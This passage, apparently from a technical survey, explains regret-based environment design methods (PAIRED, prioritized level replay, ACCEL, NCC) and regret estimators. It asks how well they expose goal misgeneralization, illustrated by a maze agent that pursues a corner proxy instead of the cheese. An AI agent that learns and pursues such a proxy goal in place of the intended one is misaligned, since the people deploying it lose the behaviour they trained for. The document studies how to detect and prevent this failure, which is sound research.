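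In their tests, a separate reward model served as a proxy for true quality. The regret method reached a peak score of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, a standard training method, and 0.79 for a method that maximised worst-case value. This is encouraging for using regret to handle uncertain rewards, but the guarantee of Theorem 2 does not apply. Unlike the mouse, which can see where the cheese is, the language model cannot see which reward is correct. So in general no single policy is optimal under every plausible reward, and the smallest achievable maximum regret is above zero.

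### Which levels the guarantee covers

The deployment levels must also belong to the level space Θ. If Θ contains only mazes with the cheese in the corner, the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover mazes with the cheese outside the corner. Adding one solvable maze with the cheese elsewhere raises a corner-seeker's largest regret from 0 to almost 1. A perfect adversary can expose this regret with that one maze, however rarely a random generator would produce it.

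Abdel Sadek and colleagues reply that developers can already train agents in a very wide range of situations, using simulators, generative models that produce playable environments, and *world models*, which are learned simulations of how an environment responds to actions. These tools make the assumption more plausible, especially for tasks such as robot control that people already simulate.

The theorem assumes that each level works the same way in deployment as in training, but even a wide level space may violate this if the simulator gets the physics wrong. World models learn from recorded experience, so they are probably least reliable in situations that the recordings rarely include, which may well include revealing levels. Errors can also lead the adversary to choose a level by making its regret look higher. If a world model wrongly lets the mouse walk through a wall, the best return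 in that maze is overestimated, and a mouse that takes the real route appears to have regret. A larger space also takes longer to search, which tends to increase the adversary's error δ.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that a different approach may be necessary if every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing. They cite *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Nguyen, Danesh and colleagues, 2024), which proposes letting the agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. The agent would then have to recognise that a maze is unfamiliar before it heads for the corner.

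## Choosing an adversary that finds and repeats rare levels

The guarantee in Theorem 2 depends on an adversary that can find the levels where a policy has the most regret. No program can check all 10⁵¹ wall layouts, so practical adversaries search a tiny part of the level space and concentrate training on the high-regret levels they find. The usual starting points are PAIRED (2020), which learns to build levels; robust prioritized level replay (2021), which stores and repeats randomly generated levels; and ACCEL (2022), which also edits the levels it has stored.

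### PAIRED: a generator and a second agent

Dennis and colleagues introduced PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, in the same paper as unsupervised environment design itself. It trains three networks. The *protagonist* is the agent the designer wants to use. The *antagonist* is a second agent that plays the same levels and stands in for the best possible policy. The *generator* builds the levels. Each round of training has four steps:

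1. The generator builds a level. In the 2020 mazes, it places the agent first, then the goal, then one obstacle at a time.
2. Both agents play the level several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates all three networks. The generator and the antagonist receive the estimated regret as reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

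As with exact regret, the generator gets no reward for an unsolvable maze. If agents get more reward for faster solutions, the generator gets the most reward for the easiest maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist does not. As the protagonist improves, the generator has to build harder mazes. In a hand-designed labyrinth that none of the agents had trained on, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, while agents trained with domain randomization never did.

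PAIRED has an advantage when revealing levels are rare. Its generator places the cheese, so it doesn't matter how rarely a random process would put it outside the corner. But PAIRED can expose the protagonist's mistake only if the antagonist sometimes reaches the cheese in those mazes. If both mice head for the corner, both get zero reward whenever the cheese is elsewhere. The estimated regret is then also zero, so the generator gets no reward for building such mazes.

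*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes two further problems. The generator changes only through gradient updates, so it responds slowly when the agents change. In a car-racing task, it also tended to exploit accidental differences between the two agents by building simple tracks that suited the antagonist.

### Robust prioritized level replay: random search and a buffer

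The alternative that Jiang and colleagues propose, robust prioritized level replay, needs neither a learned generator nor a second agent. A random generator proposes levels, and a level buffer keeps those with the highest estimated regret. Training starts with an empty buffer and repeats this loop:

1. Choose at random, with a fixed probability, between a generation cycle and a replay cycle.
2. In a generation cycle, draw new levels from the random generator and let the agent play them without updating its policy.
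3. In a replay cycle, draw levels from the buffer, let the agent play them, and update its policy on that experience.
4. In both cases, estimate the agent's regret in the levels it has just played, and keep the highest-scoring levels in the buffer.

The original prioritized level replay also updated the policy on newly generated levels. Jiang and colleagues prove that this can weaken the guarantee on worst-case regret. Suppose a regret-maximising adversary provides a share p of training and a random generator provides the rest. At an *equilibrium*, neither the agent nor the adversary can do better by changing strategy alone. With returns between 0 and 1, the agent's worst-case regret at equilibrium can exceed the lowest achievable by up to 2(1 − p). At p = 0.5, this limit is 1, the largest regret possible, so it guarantees nothing. Removing the random levels from the updates makes p equal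 to 1, and the agent's worst-case regret at equilibrium is then the lowest achievable.

The agent therefore trains on less data and did better on unfamiliar test levels in their maze and car-racing experiments. In the corner mazes, seeking the cheese is also optimal on random levels, so the benefit there is mainly practical, in that ordinary mazes no longer dilute the updates.

The buffer needs a rule for choosing which levels to replay. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, give the usual one, which in slightly different notation is:

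P(i) = (1 − ρ) · kᵢ^(−1/b) / Σⱼ kⱼ^(−1/b) + ρ · (c − cᵢ) / Σⱼ (c − cⱼ)

Here kᵢ is the rank of level i by score, with 1 the highest. The *temperature* b controls how strongly the rule favours top-ranked levels. The counter c is the number of draws the program has made, and cᵢ is the value of c when the program last drew level i. The difference c − cᵢ is the level's *staleness*, and ρ sets the weight given to staleness.

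Ranking the scores makes their scale irrelevant. Staleness matters because a stored score describes the agent as it was when it last played the level. A maze that the mouse failed to solve early in training may be easy for it now, but the program corrects the score only when it replays the maze.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues set both b and ρ to 0.1. The exponent −1/b is then −10, so the second-ranked level gets 1/1,024 of the first-ranked level's weight. Each draw picks the top-ranked level about 90% of the time, and almost all of the remaining draws depend on staleness.

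### How far replay can multiply a rare level

The 2025 settings show how many levels this loop can sample when revealing levels are very rare. In the corner task, each method used 200 million environment steps for policy updates. One cycle runs 256 copies of the environment in parallel for 128 steps each, or 32,768 steps, so training includes about 6,100 replay cycles. Robust prioritized level replay ran an average of two generation cycles per replay cycle, or about 12,200 in total. Each generation cycle sampled 256 new levels, for a total of about 3.1 million.

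At a revealing share α of 0.00001, about 31 of those levels are revealing. Even if all 31 stayed in the 4,096-level buffer, they would fill only 0.8% of it.

| α | Revealing levels sampled | Largest share of the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 31 | 0.8% |
| 0.0001 | 310 | 8% |
| 0.001 | 3,100 | 76% |
| 0.01 | 31,000 | 100% |

These figures assume that each parallel environment keeps one level for a whole cycle. This is inferred from the number of environments, and it is plausible because an episode can last the full 128 steps. If each environment instead loaded a new level whenever an episode ended, and episodes averaged 16 steps, the search would cover eight times as many levels. At α = 0.00001, it would find about 250 revealing levels, enough to fill 6% of the buffer. On the other hand, some levels from the "revealing" generator are useless because walls seal off the cheese or the cheese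 lands in the corner by chance.

The agent could also train on revealing levels more often than their share of the buffer suggests. Once a corner-seeking mouse has mastered ordinary mazes, the 31 revealing ones should have the highest regret and rank highest. If a replay batch of 256 can't contain the same level twice, about 31 of its levels, or 12%, would be revealing. If levels can repeat, the top-ranked maze alone could fill about 90% of the batch. Under domain randomization, the share of revealing levels would stay at 0.001%.

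That is the best case at the end of training. The adversary finds revealing levels gradually, about one for every 200 replay cycles. Early on, the mouse does badly in every maze, so the revealing ones don't stand out. A regret estimate based on the mouse's own past returns can also miss a maze where the mouse has never reached the cheese. In the 2025 experiments, revealing levels made up a smaller share of the adversaries' choices as α fell, which would not happen with a perfect adversary.

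Another drawback of repetition is that a mouse playing the same 31 mazes thousands of times could memorise the routes without learning to seek cheese in general.

Replay also can't repeat a level that the generator never produced. At α = 0.0000001, a training run would sample about 0.3 revealing levels on average, and roughly 73% of runs would sample none. At α = 0, no run would ever sample one.

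### ACCEL: editing stored levels

*Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels*, or ACCEL, comes from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022). It keeps the loop of robust prioritized level replay and adds an edit cycle after each replay cycle:

1. Copy the levels the agent has just replayed and make small random changes to the copies.
2. Let the agent play the edited copies without updating its policy.
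3. Estimate its regret in them, and store the copies that score high enough.

In the main 2025 experiments, ACCEL made 12 edits to each copied level. In the corner task, each edit added or removed a wall or moved the mouse's starting square. ACCEL ran one generation cycle per replay cycle, so it sampled about 1.6 million fresh levels, half as many as robust prioritized level replay. At α = 0.00001, about 16 of ACCEL's fresh levels would be revealing.

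However, each revealing maze found can lead to more. The edits leave the cheese where it is, so an edited copy of a revealing maze is also revealing unless a new wall seals off the cheese. Suppose the buffer contains one revealing maze, ACCEL replays as many revealing mazes as fit in each batch, and every replay yields one copy worth storing. The number of revealing mazes then doubles each cycle until it reaches 256, after 8 cycles, and grows by 256 per cycle after that. Revealing mazes would fill the buffer after 23 of the 6,100 replay cycles.

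Real growth is slower because some edits block the route and because the copies' scores fall as the mouse learns to reach the cheese. But once ACCEL has found and kept one revealing maze, growth no longer depends on α.

ACCEL relies on regret varying smoothly, so that a small change to a high-regret level usually gives another high-regret level. For a corner-seeking mouse, this is true of most changes to the walls but not of changes to the cheese's position. Moving the cheese a short way out of the corner can raise regret from 0 to almost 1. Because regret doesn't rise gradually between an ordinary maze and a revealing one, ACCEL can turn one into the other only when an edit happens to move the cheese out of the corner. If its edits can do this, ACCEL can create revealing mazes even when α = 0.

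The edited copies also keep the original maze's cheese position, so 16 finds give at most 16 cheese positions, however many copies the buffer holds. The copies vary the walls and starting squares, which makes routes harder to memorise, but the mouse could still learn to fetch cheese from the positions in the buffer and ignore it elsewhere.

Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, shows that successive edits can turn simple lava grids, mazes and terrains for a two-legged walker into difficult ones. At each stage, the edited level had high regret for the agent at that time. This is good evidence that ACCEL can keep pace with an improving agent, although it concerns the agent's skill and not which goal it learned.

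ACCEL and robust prioritized level replay take about the same amount of compute to run. In the 2025 settings, both collect roughly three cycles of experience for every cycle that updates the policy, whereas domain randomization updates the policy on every cycle. Training took about 80 minutes on one graphics processor in the two cheese tasks, compared with 40 for domain randomization. The time probably doubled rather than tripled because the extra cycles don't update the policy.

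### Why equilibrium guarantees do not carry over

Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist in PAIRED follows a minimax-regret policy at equilibrium if the antagonist and generator jointly choose their best response to it. They treat these two as one player in a zero-sum game against the protagonist, then apply the minimax theorem. Jiang and colleagues extend the equilibrium argument to robust prioritized level replay. Neither proof shows that training reaches an equilibrium, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that training several agents together may not converge.

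*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) explains why training is unlikely to reach a minimax-regret equilibrium. The PAIRED proof assumes that the agent chooses from a finite list of policies. Players can mix their options with any probabilities, and the average payoff is linear in those probabilities. Real training instead adjusts the weights of neural networks, which makes the problem nonconvex for the agent and nonconcave for the generator, so both can get stuck at local optima. The minimax theorem no longer applies, and training can be unstable. Replay methods avoid a neural generator, but they manage their buffers with heuristics that have no convergence guarantee.

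The solution that Monette and colleagues propose, called NCC, simplifies the adversary's side of the problem. It starts with a fixed set of N levels, and the adversary only chooses the probability yᵢ of training on each one. Write x for the weights of the policy network and sᵢ(x) for the policy's regret in level i. The objective is

minimise over x: max over y of Σᵢ yᵢ sᵢ(x) + h · H(y)

where H(y) is the entropy of the probabilities, which is larger when they are more even, and h sets how much evenness counts. Each iteration has three steps:

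1. Draw training levels according to y.
2. Estimate the agent's regret in all N levels.
3. Adjust the policy to do better in the drawn levels, and shift y towards high-regret levels, using a much larger step size for y than for the policy.

The entropy term gives the adversary exactly one best response to each policy. Apart from a small minimum probability for every level, the best yᵢ is proportional to exp(sᵢ/h). Suppose h is 0.05, one revealing maze has a regret of 1, and the other 3,999 mazes have no regret. The revealing maze's weight is e²⁰, or about 500 million, times that of any other maze, so the adversary's best response is to devote nearly all of training to it.

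Monette and colleagues prove that NCC finds, in a bounded number of iterations, a policy at which the gradient of the worst-case objective is smaller than any chosen tolerance. The result requires:

- a fixed, finite set of levels, with bounded episode lengths and rewards
- a smooth policy network that gives every action at least some minimum probability
- a minimum probability for every level
- suitable step sizes and large enough batches
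- a score that makes the game zero-sum, such as regret

They describe this as the field's first convergence guarantee, but it is much weaker than what Theorem 2 needs. A small gradient means that slight changes to the policy would barely improve the worst case, but the worst-case regret may still be large. A corner-seeking mouse that almost never stumbles on the cheese might meet this condition, because slight changes in its behaviour would hardly affect its chance of getting there. The tolerance in this theorem therefore can't replace ε in Theorem 2. The theorem also guarantees only that some policy reached during training meets the condition, and that need not be the final policy.

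Requiring a fixed set of levels is especially awkward when revealing levels are rare. If α is 0.00001, a random set of 4,000 levels has about a 96% chance of containing no revealing level. The practical version of NCC can keep sampling new levels and swapping them for low-scoring ones, and it uses a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm instead of the simpler one in the proof. The theorem does not cover either change.

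The practical version still performs well. In a maze benchmark where Monette and colleagues could calculate the best possible return, NCC with regret as its score clearly beat the other methods on the hardest solvable levels. In two more complex environments, they got their best results with other scores, which do not make the game zero-sum.

### New level generators and the missing test

*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert et al., 2025) lets the adversary vary the task as well as the level. Its system, ATLAS, pairs mazes with instructions such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". Most random pairs are impossible, for example because the maze has no ball.

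ATLAS applies robust prioritized level replay or ACCEL to these pairs, and ACCEL's edits can change either half of a pair. If the agent completed only part of a task, such as reaching the ball but not the square, an edit can make reaching the ball the whole task or start a new problem from where the agent stopped.

Domain randomization solved almost none of the test problems. Robust prioritized level replay and ACCEL did about equally well on average, but ACCEL did better on the problems where agents performed worst. This supports editing levels when useful ones are scarce, though useful levels were scarce here because most levels were impossible to solve, not because few revealed a proxy goal.

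Mitsides and colleagues' system, DiCode, trains an agent to play Craftax, a complex survival game, on levels that a language model writes as computer programs. DiCode selects an existing level that the agent solves at least half the time and whose variants, if any, it solves less than a quarter of the time. The language model then describes a new variation of that level and writes the code for it, and DiCode checks that the code runs. The agent still spends a fifth of its training in the original game. DiCode's agents averaged a 17% higher return than agents trained with the strongest earlier method, and they won some late-game fights that agents trained with earlier methods never won.

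A generator like this could help with unknown proxies, because it can change features that the designer never thought to make adjustable. A language model might move the cheese because its position usually varies between mazes. But DiCode's language model also writes a goal for each level, and the agent earns a bonus for achieving it, so a mistake in that goal could teach the agent the wrong thing. DiCode also favours levels that the agent solves only some of the time, so it would give no priority to a maze where a corner-seeking mouse always fails.

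No one has directly tested these newer systems for goal misgeneralization. The main experiments on NCC, ATLAS and DiCode measure returns and success rates, but don't test whether an agent pursues a proxy goal instead of the intended one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested robust prioritized level replay and ACCEL, but not PAIRED. They also say that nobody had studied goal misgeneralization under adversaries that seek diverse levels or levels of intermediate difficulty.

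A designer can test an adversary's search by planting a rare feature. For example, the random generator could produce one maze in 100,000 with a door that the agent has never learned to open. If these mazes don't become more common in replay, the adversary would probably also miss equally rare mazes that reveal an unknown proxy goal. An increase would be weaker evidence that the adversary can find such mazes, because the agent's failure to open a door may be easier to detect than its pursuit of the wrong goal.

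## Estimating regret when the best possible return is unknown

Regret is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy gets. The policy's return is easy to estimate by having the agent play the level several times and averaging the results. The best possible return is harder to find because it requires an optimal policy for that level, which is what training is meant to produce. Most adversaries therefore rank levels with a *regret estimator*, a formula that approximates regret from information that training already generates.

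Errors in the estimator weaken the guarantee of Theorem 2. Suppose every estimate is within m of the true regret. The estimate may then be m too low for the level with the highest true regret and m too high for another level, so the level with the highest estimate may have up to 2m less regret than the worst one. The adversary's error η is therefore at most 2m, and the bound on the loss in deployment becomes ε + 2m. If a revealing maze has a true regret of 1 and an estimate of 0, m is at least 1 and the bound allows any return.

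### Scores based on the agent's predictions

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms train a *value network* alongside the policy to predict the return that the current policy will collect from then on. Here, v(sₜ) is the prediction at step t, rₜ is the reward at that step, and T is the length of the episode. Jiang and colleagues proposed two regret estimators that use these predictions.

*Positive value loss* measures how far the agent does better than predicted:

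(1/T) · Σₜ max( Σₖ (γλ)^(k−t) · dₖ , 0 ), with dₖ = rₖ + γ · v(sₖ₊₁) − v(sₖ)

The inner sum runs from step t to the end of the episode. Each dₖ is the amount by which a single step turned out better or worse than predicted, and λ, between 0 and 1, controls the weight of later steps. When λ is 1, the inner sum is the return the agent collected from step t onward minus the return the network predicted. If the inner sum is negative, the formula counts it as zero.

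Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is highly biased, because the predictions describe the current policy, which may be far from optimal. If a corner-seeking mouse collects nothing in a revealing maze, its return can't exceed a prediction of zero or more, so at λ = 1 the maze scores 0. The original prioritized level replay used the absolute value of the inner sum, which also counts outcomes worse than predicted. That version would give the maze a positive score while the value network still predicted reward there. But it would do the same for unsolvable mazes, and both scores would shrink as the network learned to predict no reward.

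*Maximum Monte Carlo*, or MaxMC, compares the predictions with R_max, the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the level:

(1/T) · Σₜ ( R_max − v(sₜ) )

R_max doesn't fall when the policy gets worse, which removes some of the bias. The score still depends on the accuracy of the value network, and R_max is close to the best possible return only if the agent has already played the level well at least once.

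### Scores based on observed returns

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two regret estimators that don't need a value network. Their *max-latest* estimator is the highest return ever recorded in a level minus the current policy's average return there. Their *oracle-latest* estimator replaces the recorded maximum with the true one, which a graph algorithm calculates for each maze. If the shortest route to the cheese takes n steps, the best discounted return is γⁿ⁻¹. The only error left in *oracle-latest* comes from sampling the policy's average return. Most tasks have no algorithm that can calculate the true maximum, but they included this estimator to simulate a better one than is currently available in practice.

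In a deterministic level, max-latest can't overstate the best possible return, because the agent has achieved the recorded one, but it can when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose a level pays 1 or 0 on a coin toss, whatever the agent does. Every policy averages 0.5 and has no regret, but after one lucky episode the level's estimated regret is about 0.5. This estimate never falls, so the adversary may keep replaying a level from which the agent can learn nothing.

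The PAIRED method of Dennis and colleagues estimates regret as the antagonist's highest return minus the protagonist's average return. This estimate can be accurate even when the two agents are equally skilled. If each solves a maze half the time, the antagonist will probably succeed at least once in several attempts, so the estimate will be about 0.5, which is the protagonist's true regret. The method fails when neither agent ever succeeds.

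### A maze the agent has never solved

In a revealing maze where the cheese is worth about 1 and the corner-seeking mouse has never reached it, the true regret is about 1. The highest recorded return and the average return are both 0, so max-latest scores the maze 0. It also scores an unsolvable maze 0, which is correct because no policy could do better there. The mouse's returns are identical in the two mazes, so no formula that uses only those returns can distinguish them.

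A mouse usually has some small chance of reaching the cheese by accident. If the chance is 1% per attempt, the probability that it fails 50 times in a row is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. A single success raises the score to almost 1. The mouse needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, and about 3,000 if its chance per attempt is 0.1%.

New mazes get far fewer attempts than this. In the 2025 settings, one failed attempt can use all 128 steps of a cycle, so the mouse may get only one try before the adversary decides whether to keep the maze. If each try has a 1% chance of success, only about 31 of the 3,100 revealing mazes that robust prioritized level replay samples at α = 0.001 would get a high score. The others would score 0 and probably not enter the buffer, so the mouse would never try them again. Oracle-latest would give a high score to every solvable revealing maze.

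Early training makes the problem somewhat less severe. An agent wanders more before it has learned to head for the corner, so it may reach the cheese by luck, and max-latest keeps that return on record while the maze stays in the buffer. Luck helps less in longer tasks such as Keys and Chests, where Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute the poor performance of ACCEL with max-latest to biased estimates.

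### What the usual scores select

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (*No Regrets*, 2024) tested whether positive value loss and MaxMC select the levels they should. Their main task was JaxNav, in which a simulated robot steers to a goal using a laser range sensor. They ran the best agent trained by prioritized level replay with MaxMC on random levels and chose 2,500 of them, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1. They then ran the agent again on those levels and compared each level's scores with its success rate p.

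If success is worth 1 and the level is solvable, regret is about 1 − p, where p is the agent's success rate, so a good estimator should give lower scores as p rises. But MaxMC rose slightly with p, and positive value loss varied so much that it ranked many levels the agent had already mastered alongside more useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value network is the cause. The robot sees only part of its surroundings, which makes returns hard to predict, and the network's prediction errors affect both scores.

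They also compared the scores with *learnability*, defined as p(1 − p). Here p is the chance that an attempt gives the agent a success to learn from, and 1 − p is the room for improvement, so the product roughly measures expected improvement. It peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability, and positive value loss correlated only weakly.

The level buffers had the same problem. Averaged over training, they contained:

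| Method and score | Mean success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritized level replay, positive value loss | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Prioritized level replay, MaxMC | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Sampling For Learnability | 0.59 | 0.22 |

A mean success rate of 0.85 with almost no learnability implies that the agent nearly always solved most of these levels and almost never solved the rest.

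Rutherford and colleagues propose the method in the last row. In JaxNav, it tests the agent in 5,000 new random levels after every 50 policy updates, keeps the 100 with the highest learnability, and trains on those. To evaluate it, they sampled 10,000 solvable levels, found the ones where each agent did worst, and tested the agent on those again. Agents trained by learnability did better on their worst levels than agents trained by other methods did on theirs, both in JaxNav and in two grid-world tasks, MiniGrid and XLand-MiniGrid. Average success over all the JaxNav levels was similar for every method.

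Two further experiments suggest that regret is a sound objective and that the estimators were at fault. In JaxNav, an idealised method that ranked only solvable levels, by their failure rate (1 − p), matched learnability. The existing replay methods also improved when the team replaced MaxMC with learnability and changed nothing else. The idealised method depended on knowing which levels were solvable. It did poorly when it chose from all levels, because unsolvable levels have a success rate of 0 and so get the highest score.

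### Why learnability can miss revealing levels

A level that reveals a proxy goal may have high regret and very low learnability. The table is for a solvable, deterministic level in which success is worth 1. The last column gives the average max-latest score after 50 attempts.

| Success rate p | True regret | Learnability | Average max-latest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
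| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If a corner-seeking mouse reaches the cheese in 1% of its attempts at a maze, its regret there is 0.99 and the maze's learnability is about 0.01. An ordinary maze where the mouse gets lost 1% of the time has the same learnability but a regret of only 0.01. An adversary that ranks mazes by learnability ranks these two equally, and ranks any maze that the mouse solves about half the time above both. The max-latest average of 0.38 is also misleading, because an individual maze scores either 0 or almost 1.

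Measured learnability can be even lower than true learnability. The default setting of 2,000 steps per level allows about 15 failed attempts of 128 steps each. With a 1% success rate, all 15 attempts fail 86% of the time, which makes the measured learnability 0.

An adversary that scores mazes by learnability might still reach these mazes in stages. A corner-seeking mouse may often bump into cheese that lies close to its usual route. If it does so in 30% of its attempts at a maze, that maze has a learnability of 0.21, so the adversary would probably choose it. Training there could teach the mouse to approach cheese, which would raise its success rate in harder revealing mazes. Neither Rutherford and colleagues nor Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this.

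Rutherford and colleagues tried another score that looks better suited to revealing levels. It approximates regret but gives 0 to any level the agent never solves, so a maze with p = 0.01 would rank near the top once the mouse had succeeded there. This score did about as well as learnability in JaxNav but worse in XLand-MiniGrid.

### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) adds a second term to positive value loss. A separate network predicts what the agent will observe after each action, and the new term is the average prediction error multiplied by a fixed weight. The reasoning is that regret depends partly on future returns, which are hard to estimate when the effects of actions are hard to predict. TRACED also favours levels that seem to help the agent with other levels, giving a level extra credit if, after the agent trains on that level, the estimated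 difficulty of the levels in the next replay round falls.

Cho and colleagues built these scores into ACCEL. In 12 unfamiliar MiniGrid mazes, their agents solved 66% on average after 10,000 policy updates. Standard ACCEL solved 54% at that point and 60% after 20,000. On rough terrain, a simulated two-legged walker averaged a return of 90 after 10,000 updates, compared with 50 for ACCEL. The prediction error accounted for most of the gain. In a separate maze comparison, removing it cut the solve rate from 70% to 40%, while removing the credit for helping other levels cut the rate only to 65%.

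Prediction error probably wouldn't help much with a corner-seeking mouse. Walls and movement work the same way wherever the cheese is, so a revealing maze is about as predictable as an ordinary one. Cho and colleagues also warn that the error becomes noisy when actions have random effects.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, derive a lower bound on regret. Suppose the level is deterministic and the value network is exactly right about the current policy. An agent could repeat the actions it took up to step t and then carry on with its current policy. It would expect a return of

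r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹rₜ₋₁ + γᵗ · v(sₜ)

The best possible return is at least the largest of these totals over all steps t. Subtracting v(s₀), the current policy's expected return, gives a lower bound on regret. The bound is large when an agent reaches a promising position and then fails to make use of it, whereas positive value loss is large when an agent does better than expected.

Value networks are inaccurate in practice, so the bound can overstate regret. Mead and colleagues therefore average several shorter-range versions of the bound over the episode and give a score of 0 to any level the agent has never solved. They call the result *maximised negative advantage*.

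They tested it in ordinary mazes, in mazes with a key and a locked door, and in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The table gives average solve rates on hand-designed test levels, with PLR standing for prioritized level replay:

| Score | Mazes, PLR | Mazes, ACCEL | Key mazes, PLR | Key mazes, ACCEL | Sokoban, PLR | Sokoban, ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive value loss | 75% | 87% | 3% | 45% | 13% | 16% |
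| MaxMC | 83% | 86% | 29% | 72% | 36% | 51% |
| Maximised negative advantage | 92% | 91% | 84% | 90% | 36% | 21% |

Of these tests, the key mazes most resemble the problem of rare revealing levels, because the agent can ignore the key in most random levels but needs it in every test level. Prioritized level replay with either of the older scores did worse than domain randomization, which has no adversary and solved 52% of the test levels. Sampling For Learnability solved 68%. PAIRED did extremely badly, and Mead and colleagues suggest that its antagonist never learned to use the key either, because it trained on the same levels as the protagonist.

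In Sokoban, MaxMC was much better with ACCEL. Mead and colleagues suspect this is because most random Sokoban levels are impossible and many of the solvable ones are already hard, so there is less need for a score that favors difficult levels.

They also used the new score to train a level generator that builds each part of a maze only when the agent first sees it. The generator can then receive feedback throughout the episode, which makes it easier to tell which of its choices mattered. Agents trained on its levels solved 80% of the test levels in key mazes of 21 by 21 squares, compared with 43% for agents trained with prioritized level replay using the same score. Training took about four times as long.

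Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, stop estimating regret and measure how much a level changes the policy. The program makes a trial update using the agent's experience in the level, records how far the network's weights move, and discards the update. If x stands for the weights and a for the step size, the score is

‖x_new − x_old‖² / a

The score is justified by a first-order approximation. Let g be the gradient of expected return in the level. A small gradient step with step size a changes the weights by a·g and improves the return by about g · (a·g), which equals the score. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this derivation is idealised. Practical algorithms often clip or rescale gradients, and noise can move the weights a long way without improving the policy.

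PACE's average solve rate on 12 unfamiliar MiniGrid mazes, taken over the middle half of the results, was 96%, compared with 81% for the best earlier method. In the survival game Craftax, the corresponding scores were 0.694 and 0.618, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference could be chance.

None of these three scores fixes the problem with the maze that the mouse has never solved. Once the value network has learned to predict zero return there, positive value loss is 0, so TRACED's score depends only on its prediction error. Maximised negative advantage is 0 by definition. PACE's score is also close to 0, because without rewards or wrong predictions the trial update has almost nothing to reinforce or discourage. Distinguishing this maze from an unsolvable one requires information from outside the agent's own experience.

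### Choosing a score and checking it

Oracle-latest is the best choice if a program can solve the levels. This may be possible even when the task is hard for the agent, because a solver can inspect the whole level and search for as long as it needs. A solver that finds a good but suboptimal route is also useful. In a deterministic level, its return is a lower bound on the best possible return, so the designer can use it in place of the agent's record whenever it is higher.

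Without a solver, max-latest is a reasonable default for deterministic tasks if the agent gets many attempts at each new level. These attempts can take little compute because they don't update the policy. In MiniGrid, Rutherford and colleagues tested the agent in up to 25,000 levels in parallel, which took about 2 seconds per round, compared with 35 seconds for training. Some attempts could come from early versions of the agent that still explore widely, since a success by any policy proves that the level is solvable.

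There is good evidence that using learnability improves skill in tasks that end in success or failure. A designer who is also worried about proxy goals should not rely on it alone and could reserve part of the level buffer for levels with high max-latest scores.

Small levels that a program can solve exactly make it possible to check an estimator before relying on it:

1. Choose a known proxy, such as the corner, and train an agent without any levels that reveal it, so that the agent probably follows the proxy.
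2. Let the agent play a mix of ordinary, revealing and unsolvable levels, with as many attempts at each as the real adversary would allow.
3. Calculate the true regret in every level and rank the levels by it.
4. Count how many of the revealing levels with high regret the estimator would place in the buffer.

A high overall correlation between estimated and true regret does not ensure that the adversary will find the revealing levels. Suppose that 10 levels out of 1,000 are revealing and have the highest regret, and that the estimator ranks them last but puts the other 990 in the correct order. The rank correlation is still 0.94, yet the adversary would miss every revealing level.

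If the score uses a value network, the designer should repeat the check during training, because the network's errors change as it learns. It also helps to train separate agents on the small levels, some with the practical estimator and some with the exact one. If only the exact estimator brings revealing levels into the buffer, the practical one needs improvement. If neither does, the adversary probably isn't finding those levels.

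## Testing which goal the agent learned: the 2025 maze experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues made this comparison in three small maze tasks. They trained agents with domain randomization and with two regret-based adversaries, running each adversary with both a practical regret estimator and an exact one. They varied the share of revealing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and checked whether the agents that failed were following the proxy goal or navigating poorly.

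### Three mazes and their proxy goals

The three tasks are simplified versions of ones that Langosco and colleagues used. In each, a mouse moves up, down, left or right on a 13-by-13 grid with walls, for at most 128 steps. The network receives the whole maze as a stack of grids of zeros and ones, called channels, each marking one kind of thing, such as the walls or the mouse. These channels contain everything relevant about the level, so the agent can always tell which level it is in, as Theorem 2 requires.

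In *Cheese in the Corner*, the task with the corner-seeking mouse, the mouse would receive a reward of 1 under the proxy goal the first time it enters the top-left corner.

*Cheese on a Dish* adds a dish to the maze. In ordinary levels the cheese lies on the dish, and in revealing levels the two are usually on different squares. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. Touching either object ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to the dish first can no longer reach the cheese. A mouse that visits the corner first still can.

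When the cheese is always on the dish, it is not obvious which of the two a network will learn to pursue. The researchers therefore marked the dish's position in six channels and the cheese's in only one, which makes the dish easier to detect and the failure clearer.

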